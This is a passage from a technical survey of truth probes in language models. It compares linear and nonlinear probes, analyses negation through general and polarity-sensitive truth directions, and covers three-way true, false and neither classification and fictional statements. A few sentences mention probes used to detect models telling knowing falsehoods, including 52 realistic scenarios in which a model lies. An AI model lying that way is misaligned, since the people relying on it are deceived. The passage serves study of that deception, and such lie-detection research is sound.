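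Graded truth values resolve the liar sentence, but not every sentence that refers to its own truth. Let truth run from 0 to 1, and let "not" turn a value v into 1 − v. The liar sentence then needs a value that satisfies v = 1 − v, and ½ does. This works because negation is continuous on this scale, and every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself leaves at least one value unchanged. The sentence "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent value. If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or higher, it is false and should score 0. The cut-off makes the function discontinuous, so it can change every value, as it does here. One can prohibit such statements, but English contains them. Jansma adds that an ordinary logistic probe doesn't follow this graded logic merely because its outputs lie between 0 and 1.

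The argument does not favor any of the four candidate structures, because it doesn't depend on the probe being linear. It applies equally to a curved boundary, or to a human judge whose verdicts the sentence mentions. It shows that every probe gets at least one sentence wrong. It doesn't make the probe less accurate on "The city of Paris is in France", which mentions no probe, and Jansma says that truth probes remain useful. A probe meant to report the model's confidence, rather than truth itself, avoids the contradiction because it can report that confidence correctly even for a sentence the model is wrong about.

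## Probing experiments that compare flat and curved boundaries

If a model encodes truth nonlinearly, a probe that can learn a curved boundary should outperform one limited to a flat boundary. An early truth probe that could learn a curved boundary was the small neural network in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell ran 6,084 short statements on six topics through OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, then trained the network on the activations to label each statement true or false. They built most of the statements from tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and took the number from another row to write the false version, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

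Each test used a topic that was missing from the network's training data. Accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. A network of the same shape, trained on sentence vectors from the older language model BERT, scored 54%. OPT itself also scored 54% when given a few labeled examples and asked to judge whether a statement was true. In OPT, accuracy was highest at layer 20 of 32 and fell to 64% by the last layer.

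So the activations contain information about truth, but these figures don't show whether it is represented linearly, because none of the baselines was a linear probe. The network had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, giving it about 1.09 million parameters to fit on some 5,000 training sentences. A linear probe on the same activations would have 4,097.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used only flat boundaries and focused on designing the statements. They wanted these to be simple enough that the model had almost certainly learned the relevant facts, and uniform enough that they differed in little besides truth. One set follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", another gives translations of Spanish words, and a third compares numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They sampled countries for the false city statements at the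 same rates as in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. They also made versions with "not", "and" and "or", and added three less uniform sets from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies.

Their last dataset, called "likely", tests whether a probe has learned truth or only plausibility. It holds 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text whose final token is either the most probable or the hundredth most probable according to a model. A probe could confuse truth with plausibility because truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations. When the statements contain "not", the correlations become negative, at −0.63 and −0.89. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes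 the statement false.

The plots were made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, true and false statements from the curated datasets formed separate clouds along the first two of these directions. Fitting to the labels can't have produced this split, because the method does not use them. The statements were easier to separate because their templates left little besides truth to vary, and ordinary text would be unlikely to separate as cleanly. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the statements about numbers clustered by surface features instead, such as whether they contained "eighty".

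Marks and Tegmark then trained three kinds of linear probe: logistic regression, the mean difference, and contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and finds a direction that widely separates a statement from its opposite. In the two larger models, the three were about equally accurate. When trained only on the number comparisons, each labeled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Probes trained on the "likely" dataset did well on the plain translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones. Something other than plausibility must therefore separate true from false statements in those datasets.

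### What each probe can detect

In logistic regression the probability that a statement is true is

p = σ(w · h + b)

and training picks the w and b that give the correct labels the highest average log-probability. The mean-difference probe skips the training. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average activations of true and false statements, and h measured from the overall average, it is

p = σ(θ · h), where θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

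For test data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. If both classes are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, this points in the same direction as logistic regression. A neural-network probe with one hidden layer is

p = σ(u · ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

where ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Each hidden unit puts a crease in the boundary, and enough creases can approximate any curve. Azaria and Mitchell's network stacks three such layers, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* uses the same layer sizes for its nonlinear probe.

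The mean-difference and logistic regression probes both have flat boundaries, but they can find different directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and truth adds +1 or −1 to the first. An unrelated feature, such as how formal the sentence is, adds +2 or −2 to both. True statements then sit at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The mean difference is (2, 0), exactly the direction in which truth moves the activation. It is a mediocre probe, with an AUC of 0.75, because it ranks the formal false statement above the informal true one. Logistic regression finds the first coordinate minus the second, which is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. This separates true from false perfectly, but its direction, (1, −1), is not the one in which truth moves the activation. Marks and Tegmark favor the mean difference partly for this reason, and in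 their interventions it usually changed the model's output more.

Neither the mean difference nor logistic regression can detect a code in which the class averages coincide. Suppose the true statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero. Logistic regression fails because of a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues, cited by Marks and Tegmark, which shows that when the class averages are equal, no flat predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant, for cross-entropy and other convex losses. A network with two hidden units can separate the classes. With coordinates a and b, ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) equals 2 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. The vector-length code from the first section is another example of a code with equal class averages.

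The theorem also implies that if a linear probe works at all on fresh examples of the same kind, the average activations for true and false statements must differ. Truth then can't be encoded purely in the length of the activation vector or in how two features combine. The signal could still lie partly in the difference between averages and partly in a curved boundary, and measuring the curved part requires comparing flat and curved boundaries directly.

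### Eleven models on TruthfulQA

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison so far in *The Confidence Manifold*. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave eleven models, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, a question and a ready-made answer, and recorded the activation at the last token. No question appeared in both training and test data. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.80 for GPT-2, the smallest model, 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.95 for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest. The best layer was the last in the GPT-2 family and between 46% and 75% of the way up in the other models.

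In a multiple-choice test on Qwen2 7B, the AUC was 0.96 for answers supplied to the model and 0.69 for answers it had generated itself. The geometry described below is how models represent supplied answers.

To find out how many dimensions the signal needs, Cho and colleagues used partial least squares, which picks out directions one at a time by how strongly they covary with the label. They kept the first k directions and trained a linear probe on those alone.

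| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 32 | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.813 | 4 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 |

All eleven models peaked between 2 and 8. Qwen2 7B peaked at 2, 3 and 5 on other question sets, and at 12 in a simpler version of the TruthfulQA experiment, though its score at 12 was barely higher than at 8.

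The probe inside the subspace is still linear, so it produces one score along one vector. The sweep therefore can't show that models have between two and eight truth signals. For a two-valued label, the first direction of partial least squares is the mean difference. The figures are consistent with this, since the mean difference without any projection gives 0.719 in GPT-2. Later directions can help even if they contain nothing about truth, as the second coordinate did in the example with formal sentences by letting the probe cancel the interference. Using the best number of dimensions instead of one adds between 0.024 and 0.068 AUC. Cho and colleagues don't claim to know what the extra dimensions encode.

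They draw a strong conclusion from the decline after the peak. They argue that if correctness were spread over many directions, adding more would at worst make no difference, so the later directions must be noise. But partial least squares uses the training labels to choose every direction, and with a limited number of labels, the later ones will fit coincidences in the training data however the model stores truth. The decline probably depends on the size of the dataset as well as the geometry.

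The next experiment used the first eight dimensions and replaced the linear probe with other classifiers. The simplest picks the class whose average is nearer, which gives a flat boundary halfway between the two averages. A nearest-neighbor classifier picks the most common label among the ten closest training examples. A kernel support vector machine fits a smooth, curved boundary. The convex-hull method encloses each class in the smallest shape without dents and measures the distance to that shape.

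| Model | Linear probe | Two class averages | Nearest neighbors | Kernel SVM | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.757 | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.714 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.851 |

Cho and colleagues report that the other methods score within 0.02 of the linear probe, which slightly understates the gap. Nearest neighbors and the kernel machine score up to 0.03 lower, and the convex hull up to 0.05 lower. None of the three beats the linear probe by more than 0.002 in any of the nine models tested.

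On Qwen2 7B, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.910. Classifiers with two centers per class reached 0.886, and those with three reached 0.897. If true answers had formed several separate clusters, the extra centers should have helped. One curved method, quadratic discriminant analysis, scored higher than logistic regression, at 0.921. It lets the two classes' distributions differ in shape as well as position, but its gain of about 0.01 was smaller than the variation of about 0.04 between test folds.

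The comparison could miss nonlinear structure because the curved classifiers received only eight directions, which Cho and colleagues had chosen by their linear relation to the label. In the example with true statements at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), neither coordinate covaries with truth, so partial least squares would have no basis for keeping either one, and the kernel machine could not find the pattern. The comparison does show that curved boundaries offer no useful improvement within the eight chosen directions.

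Two results from the full activations partly fill the gap. The mean difference alone, after rescaling each coordinate to the same variance, gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 across nine models, which rules out a purely nonlinear code. Without the rescaling, GPT-2 dropped to 0.47 because a few very large coordinates dominated the rest. The length of the activation vector, the simplest nonlinear code, gave AUCs of 0.51 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.62 in Mistral 7B. Length carries a little information about correctness in Llama and Mistral, but far less than position along the mean difference does.

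### Comparisons without the filter

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compares linear probes with neural-network probes run on whole activations. It tests four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on medical exam questions written in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. The linear probes had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80 on the textbook style. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.037 higher on average. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear probe adds nothing meaningful.

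The data don't support a conclusion that strong. With 200 test items, the intervals extend about 0.06 to either side, so they would overlap even if the true gain were several times the one observed. Both probes were also tested on the same items, so analyzing the paired differences would have been much more sensitive than checking for overlap. Mishra and colleagues picked the layer where the linear probe did best, which if anything put the network at a disadvantage. There may therefore be a real curved component, but it would be small. The linear probe's average of 0.775 is 0.275 above chance, and the network's gain is about an eighth of that.

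In other studies, the neural network did no better than the linear probes. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate of four probes, ahead of the neural network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained the same four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, in eight Llama models. From Llama 2 13B Chat upward, the differences between probes were negligible. In Llama 2 7B, all four failed on every topic, so a curved boundary did not help.

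Bigger probes show their clearest advantage with far more data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,016 varied transcripts and found that higher-capacity probes detect knowing falsehoods better. However, its largest probes also read many tokens and layers at once, so the improvement may not come from curved boundaries.

Even a clear win for a curved probe would need careful interpretation, as the Othello model from the first section shows. *How High Is 0.6?* found that on the black-and-white labels, where linear probes do poorly, a decoder given only who had placed each disc could reach 0.80. A nonlinear probe on the activations closed 45% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, yet a linear probe worked once the labels were changed to "mine" and "theirs". If a neural network beat a linear probe on truth, the reason might similarly be that "true"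 and "false" are a nonlinear function of two simple things the model represents.

### Wording, capacity and the number of labels

Comparing flat and curved boundaries means little if both probes classify statements by their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* tested a decoder that used only wording. It stayed near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets but reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the two sets of number comparisons. A statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true, whatever follows, so a probe trained and tested on those sentences shows very little about truth. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on the Spanish translations, the wording decoder fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. Wording therefore doesn't explain the transfer result that Marks and Tegmark emphasized, but it can explain their within-dataset result for numbers.

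No one has checked TruthfulQA as thoroughly. Cho and colleagues showed that answer length alone gives an AUC of only 0.54, and that probes trained on the original answers still scored 0.93 on rephrased answers to new questions. But they rephrased the answers by adding openings such as "To be precise," and "Simply put," which leaves the original wording in place. This control therefore wouldn't detect whether the incorrect answers share a vocabulary.

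The second worry is probe capacity, since a large enough probe might learn the task itself without relying on anything the model has learned. Mishra and colleagues trained a logistic probe on shuffled labels and got 0.488. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* replaced the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. On statements about animals, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mean difference. The random model receives the same words, so these probes, including the neural network, can't construct a truth signal from text that reaches them only through an untrained network.

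Having few labels biases the comparison in the other direction, toward simple probes, because estimating two averages takes fewer examples than placing a boundary freely. In GPT-2, a probe based on the class averages reached 0.69 with 25 labels, about 90% of its score with all the data. On Qwen2 7B, the same kind of probe was still ahead of logistic regression with 400 labels, 0.907 to 0.894. *Correctness Is a Direction* reported a similar result. With fifty examples, the mean difference and logistic regression were within 2.1 percentage points of each other, and using a hundred examples brought no improvement. A neural network trained on a few hundred labels can lose to a linear probe even when the true boundary is curved, because it has too few examples to learn the curve, so these results are not evidence for a flat representation over a curved one.

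Despite these caveats, there is good evidence against a mainly nonlinear representation of truth. The mean shift exists in every model anyone has examined closely and accounts for most of what any probe can extract. Curved boundaries improve AUC by 0.01 to 0.04, when they improve it at all. The evidence against several linear directions is weaker, because most of these comparisons stayed within one dataset, where one vector may be enough, and probes trained on TruthfulQA alone often fail on other question sets.

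### Why a threshold passes the same tests

The four true statements in the first section showed that a graded signal and a threshold can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. This remains true when the scores are noisy. Suppose a model has a pure threshold, scoring +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, and add normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to confidence. The AUC is then 0.92, the figure Cho and colleagues report for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. No kernel machine or neural network can improve on a flat boundary at zero. Two class averages are enough to place that boundary, and extra centers only add estimation error.

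Suppose instead that the spread within each class comes from confidence. The model's confidence is higher for some true statements than for others, the score varies with it, and the scores happen to form the same two bell curves. Every probe in this section would produce the same results, because these experiments use only the activations and a label of true or false, while the two explanations differ in the model's confidence in each statement.

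The single peak in each class doesn't distinguish a noisy threshold from a graded axis either. A noisy threshold predicts it, and so does a graded axis if the model is moderately sure of most statements and very sure or very unsure of few. In a histogram of all the scores, a noisy threshold can easily look like a continuum, because two equally large and equally wide bell curves merge into a single hump unless their centers are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.92. Even at 0.97, the highest AUC for any of the eleven models, the middle of the histogram would be only about a fifth lower than the peaks.

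A probe's probabilities can mislead in the same way. In the threshold example, by Bayes' rule, a statement with score s has log-odds of exactly 2s of being true. A logistic probe would learn this and assign a probability of 0.73 to a statement with a score of 0.5 and 0.95 to one with a score of 1.5. These probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, so 73% of statements with a score of 0.5 would be true. They would also vary smoothly with the score, but only because of noise around a signal with two values.

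## Statements that a single axis orders badly: negations, fiction and unfamiliar claims

A probe that has learned truth should handle negation, because adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes often get negated statements backward. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe for LLaMA 30B, trained it on plain statements, and tested it on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the test statements were true, but five of six probes were right less than half the time. The probes still did poorly after Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain version of every test statement to the training data, along with 550 negated statements on another topic. They concluded that the probes had learned a different feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

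*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, accepts the concern but draws the milder conclusion that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with truth, and that not all correlations are spurious. *How well do truth probes generalise* describes one plausible correlate, "close association", such as that between "Beijing" and "China". Adding "not" leaves this association in place, as it does the plausibility that Marks and Tegmark tested, so a probe for it would label "Beijing is not in China" as true. This would explain why the probes did worse than chance on negated statements, since a probe that found nothing relevant in them would be right about half the time.

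### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that the model does represent truth, but along two directions. They wrote the activation of a statement as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements.

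Suppose activations have two coordinates, with t_G = (2, 0), t_P = (0, 3) and μ = 0 for both kinds of statement. A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (4, 6), or (2, 3) after halving.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 13 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−2, −3) | −13 |
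| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 5 |

The probe separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly but has an AUC of 0 on the negated ones. Truth is still linear, because the first coordinate is 2 for both true statements and −2 for both false ones. The probe doesn't isolate this coordinate because the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3) all classify the affirmative statements perfectly.

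Whether the probe reverses depends on which of the two vectors is longer. A true negated statement gets the score

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²,

which is 4 − 9 = −5 here. If t_P were (0, 1), the score would be 3 and the probe would work on negated statements too. In real data, μ also differs between affirmative and negated statements, which shifts all the negated scores by the same amount. All of them may then fall on one side of the threshold, so that accuracy is 50% even though the AUC is still 0.

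Adding a few negated statements to the training data may not help. If they make up a share f of the data, the mean difference points along t_G + (1 − 2f) t_P, and the probe in this example still reverses unless f exceeds 28%. The share was under 10% in Levinstein and Herrmann's expanded training data. However, their probes were neural networks, which can learn more than a mean difference, so the low share is at most part of the explanation.

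Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in the same four forms and found nearly the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415, compared with −0.38 in the example above. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

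Vicidomini also pooled the differences between true and false versions of both kinds of statement and computed the direction along which these differences were largest, without using labels for negation. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. In this model, true and false versions of a statement therefore differ most along the polarity-sensitive direction, which fails to generalize.

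The example also shows how two-valued signals can look like graded confidence. The model is equally certain of all four statements, and each of its two truth signals takes only two values, but the affirmative-trained probe produces four scores: 13, 5, −5 and −13. Anyone who read these as degrees of confidence would wrongly conclude that the model is less sure about negated statements than plain ones.

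Bürger and colleagues used the two directions to build a classifier. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), which reused the classifier, explains how to fit it. The procedure first estimates the two truth directions, then uses logistic regression to find a third direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. A final logistic regression classifies each statement by its positions along the general truth direction and the third direction. Bürger and colleagues tested the classifier on 52 realistic scenarios in which a model lies, and it was right 93.8% of the time.

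### The exclusive-or objection

The product τp is, up to a choice of sign, the exclusive-or of truth and negation. With the signs in the table, it is +1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, and −1 for false affirmative statements and true negated ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts an observation by Samuel Marks that models often contain directions for exclusive-ors of features. Such directions can mislead a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements. Truth and τp are identical on those statements, so the probe may learn either, but the two disagree on every negated statement.

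A reader of an online summary of *Truth is Universal* extended this worry to the general direction, suggesting that t_G might itself be a combination of features, such as the exclusive-or of being true and being in French. Such a direction would match truth in English and reverse in French. The authors replied that they couldn't rule this out, since they couldn't test every possible change in the statements. But they noted that t_G came from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a period, and still worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, realistic lies and other final punctuation. The reply is reasonable, but each successful test excludes only combinations that involve whatever the test changed.

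Linear directions for two features don't give a model a linear direction for their exclusive-or. If one direction carries truth and another carries negation, their exclusive-or produces the diagonal pattern from the previous section, which no flat boundary can separate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested this in two small Pythia models, using sentences that declare A, B and C true or false. Linear probes could recover each value, and also whether A and B were both true. The exclusive-or of A and B required a probe with products of two coordinates, and the three-way version required products of three. The sentences stipulated what was true, so the models didn't have to recall any facts, but the result suggests that a model with a linear direction for τp has done some computation to get it.

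*Compressed Computation* also suggests why a probe might learn the right feature even when both directions exist. In its toy network, the exclusive-or requires much larger readout weights than the basic feature, with squared weights for the four groups of neurons adding up to 267 and 46 respectively. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which favors the basic feature. This offers little reassurance about negation, because Vicidomini's affirmative axis mostly picked up the signal that reverses.

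For negation, though, the exclusive-or τp simply indicates whether the sentence would be true without the "not". In the table, it is +1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both sentences about Japan. It is close to a measure of association, such as the one between Beijing and China. A model could compute τp first and then apply the "not". The truth of the whole sentence would then be the exclusive-or that the model needs extra computation to find, so it should appear later in the network.

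### Later layers and more capable models

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fits this order. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But its AUC on the negated versions was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it classified them well only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and after that the general direction explained more. This matches the formula, which implies that a probe should reverse only while t_P is longer than t_G.

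Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12, so *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* argues that their two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage and not a universal property of truth directions. Their formula can still hold if the lengths of the two vectors change from layer to layer. But the reversal then depends on which layer researchers probe, at least in this model, and a truth axis from a later layer may order plain and negated statements correctly.

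More capable models also do better. The plain-to-negated test in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* counted a topic as a success if the AUC on its negated statements was above 0.5. Llama 2 7B failed on all six topics, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B each succeeded on four, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on five, and the instruction-tuned 70B model succeeded on all six. An AUC just above 0.5 is a low bar, and the comparison used one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so a mixed result is unsurprising and a later layer might have done better. Part of the apparent effect of capability may therefore come from differences in how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

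A model can encode the truth of a negated statement and still answer wrongly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. Probes decoded the truth of the statements at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models used this information poorly when answering. Post-training repaired the answers. Laubrock traced the repair in four models. By the middle layers, it was located at the tokens after the statement, where the model turns what it has read into an answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model.

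### Invented cities and a third signal

A negated statement still has a truth value, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that some statements are neither true nor false for a model. They define a statement as true for the model if the model's knowledge supports it above some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above some threshold, and "neither" otherwise.

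Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that support for a statement and support for its negation add up to 1, as ordinary probabilities do. A model that has never encountered the city of Bissau may have little support for either "Bissau is in Congo" or "Bissau is not in Congo." If the two did add up to 1, "neither" would be the middle of a single axis, for example a confidence between 0.2 and 0.8.

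They collected about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, roughly half of them negated. For the "neither" class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each.

Their probe looks at every token of a statement, in several steps:

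1. For each class, a linear classifier learns to separate statements in that class from all others, on the assumption that at least one token in each such statement carries the signal.
2. The method picks out the highest-scoring tokens in the part of the sentence that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a second linear classifier on these.
3. A softmax combines the three resulting scores, for true, false and neither, into probabilities.
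4. Conformal prediction uses held-out statements to convert the probabilities into sets of labels that contain the correct label at a guaranteed rate.

The three-way probe classified statements much better than two-way probes did, and it transferred better to the other datasets. The two-way probes could abstain, since a statement counted as "neither" unless conformal prediction left exactly one of "true" and "false". But they still frequently labeled statements about invented things true or false with confidence. These statements therefore don't reliably fall in the middle of a true–false axis, and many have scores typical of well-known facts or obvious falsehoods.

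Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of a single axis. If they were, the directions for "true" and "false" would have a cosine of about −1, but the measured cosines were less negative. The effective rank of the pair would be about 1 for a single axis and 2 for two equally important dimensions. It averaged 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for a simpler three-way probe.

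This conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. Each direction separates one class from the other two combined, so the "neither" statements influence both the true and the false direction. Suppose that the first coordinate is truth and the second is familiarity, with true statements at (2, 1), false ones at (−2, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). True and false statements are exact opposites on the truth axis. But the average true statement minus the average of the other two classes is (3, 1), and the same calculation for false statements gives (−3, 1). The cosine between these vectors is −0.8, and it would be 0 if the familiarity coordinates were three times as large. The results are good evidence that the three classes need more than one dimension, but they are also compatible with one symmetric axis for truth and a separate one for familiarity.

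The third signal may well reflect familiarity, since all the "neither" statements contain names the model has never seen. It is also debatable whether such statements lack a truth value. Bertrand Russell would have counted a claim about a nonexistent city as false, while P. F. Strawson would have called it neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements stand in for missing knowledge and that researchers should check them against more natural examples.

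### Relabeling fiction and inventions

Fiction lets researchers separate familiarity from truth, because a model's training data may contain many statements about a place that doesn't exist. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean," to the same three datasets. They first trained the probe that separates true statements from all others. Then they retrained it with either the invented or the fictional statements labeled as true, and counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. As a control, they did the same with random vectors statistically similar to the activations.

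| Group relabeled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional statements | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all true test statements, pooled over the 16 models. The original probe accepted only about 70% of the true statements about word meanings, and relabeling the invented statements reduced this share by nearly half. But for cities, invented statements had hardly more effect than random vectors.

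This experiment changed only the labels given to the probe, not the model or its activations, so the losses reflect how the groups of statements are arranged. Dies and colleagues instead interpret the losses as a sign that unfamiliar content destabilizes the model's beliefs. If invented statements lay between true and false ones on a single axis, labeling them true would push the boundary toward the false end, and every true statement would stay on the correct side. But almost half of the true statements ended up on the wrong side, which suggests that the boundary turned, probably toward a direction that separates invented statements from everything else.

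The relative numbers of invented and true statements may have contributed. The word dataset has 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones, so most of the examples labeled "true" after relabeling were invented. In the other two datasets, true statements outnumber invented ones. But numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the word dataset also has 2,448 fictional statements, and relabeling those caused a drop of only 4.1%. The fictional statements formed a distinct cluster in the activations, while the invented ones lay closer to ordinary true and false statements. It may be easier for the probe to fit the new labels of a distinct cluster while still classifying the true statements correctly.

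Dies and colleagues then tested the models' own answers. They put 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt and asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. With invented statements in the prompt, the models stopped labelling 36.3% of the true statements about cities, 27.1% of those about medicines and 21.4% of those about words as true. With fictional statements, the figures were 26.1%, 24.6% and 18.4%, so most of the effect appeared with either kind of text. The researchers did not run a comparison with 100 ordinary statements, so much of the effect might come from having a long list of sentences before the question.

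### Scores near the middle

Facts that a model hasn't learned are a more natural test of unfamiliarity than invented cities. Vicidomini's single axis had an AUC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts but only 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, and the model completed just 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. The AUC of a probe that could use every direction also fell, from 0.989 to 0.854. The gap between the axis and the full probe therefore grew only from 0.051 to 0.062. With so few common facts, this is weak evidence for Vicidomini's suggestion that truth spreads over more dimensions when the model doesn't know a fact. The axis's lower AUC could arise because a graded signal is near zero for unknown facts or because a two-valued signal often takes the wrong value for them, so it doesn't favor either kind of signal.

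Even a score that is clearly near zero has several possible explanations, and they imply different levels of confidence.

| Statement | Why the score might be near zero | What confidence would be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| This fair coin will land heads | The model has learned that the odds are even | 0.5 |
| Mâcon has more than 30,000 inhabitants | The model has information about the city but not about its size | Perhaps near 0.5 |
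| Staakess is located in Marbate | The model has seen neither name | Well below 0.5, since most pairings of a city and a country are wrong |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | The statement is true in a cartoon and not in the world | High or low, depending on what the question means |

The problem may also lie in the probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that an output of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe can't distinguish true from false in that part of the activation space. A logistic probe outputs 0.5 wherever its score is zero, even if its training data included no similar statements. A mixed dataset can therefore make a threshold signal look graded. If familiar statements score +3 or −3 and invented ones score about 0, the histogram fills in around zero and the scores may correlate with confidence among the true statements, even though the signal isn't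 graded within any group.

Researchers can separate some of these cases by measuring familiarity independently and comparing scores with log-odds within each kind of statement. They can also compare statements with their negations, if the probe handles negation correctly. If a model's confidence in a statement is 0.5, its confidence in the negation should also be 0.5. If its confidence in "Staakess is located in Marbate" is low because the pairing is unlikely, its confidence in "Staakess is not located in Marbate" should be high. Low support for both versions would instead suggest the third category that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose, which no single probability can express.

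## Transfer tests across tasks, layers and instructions

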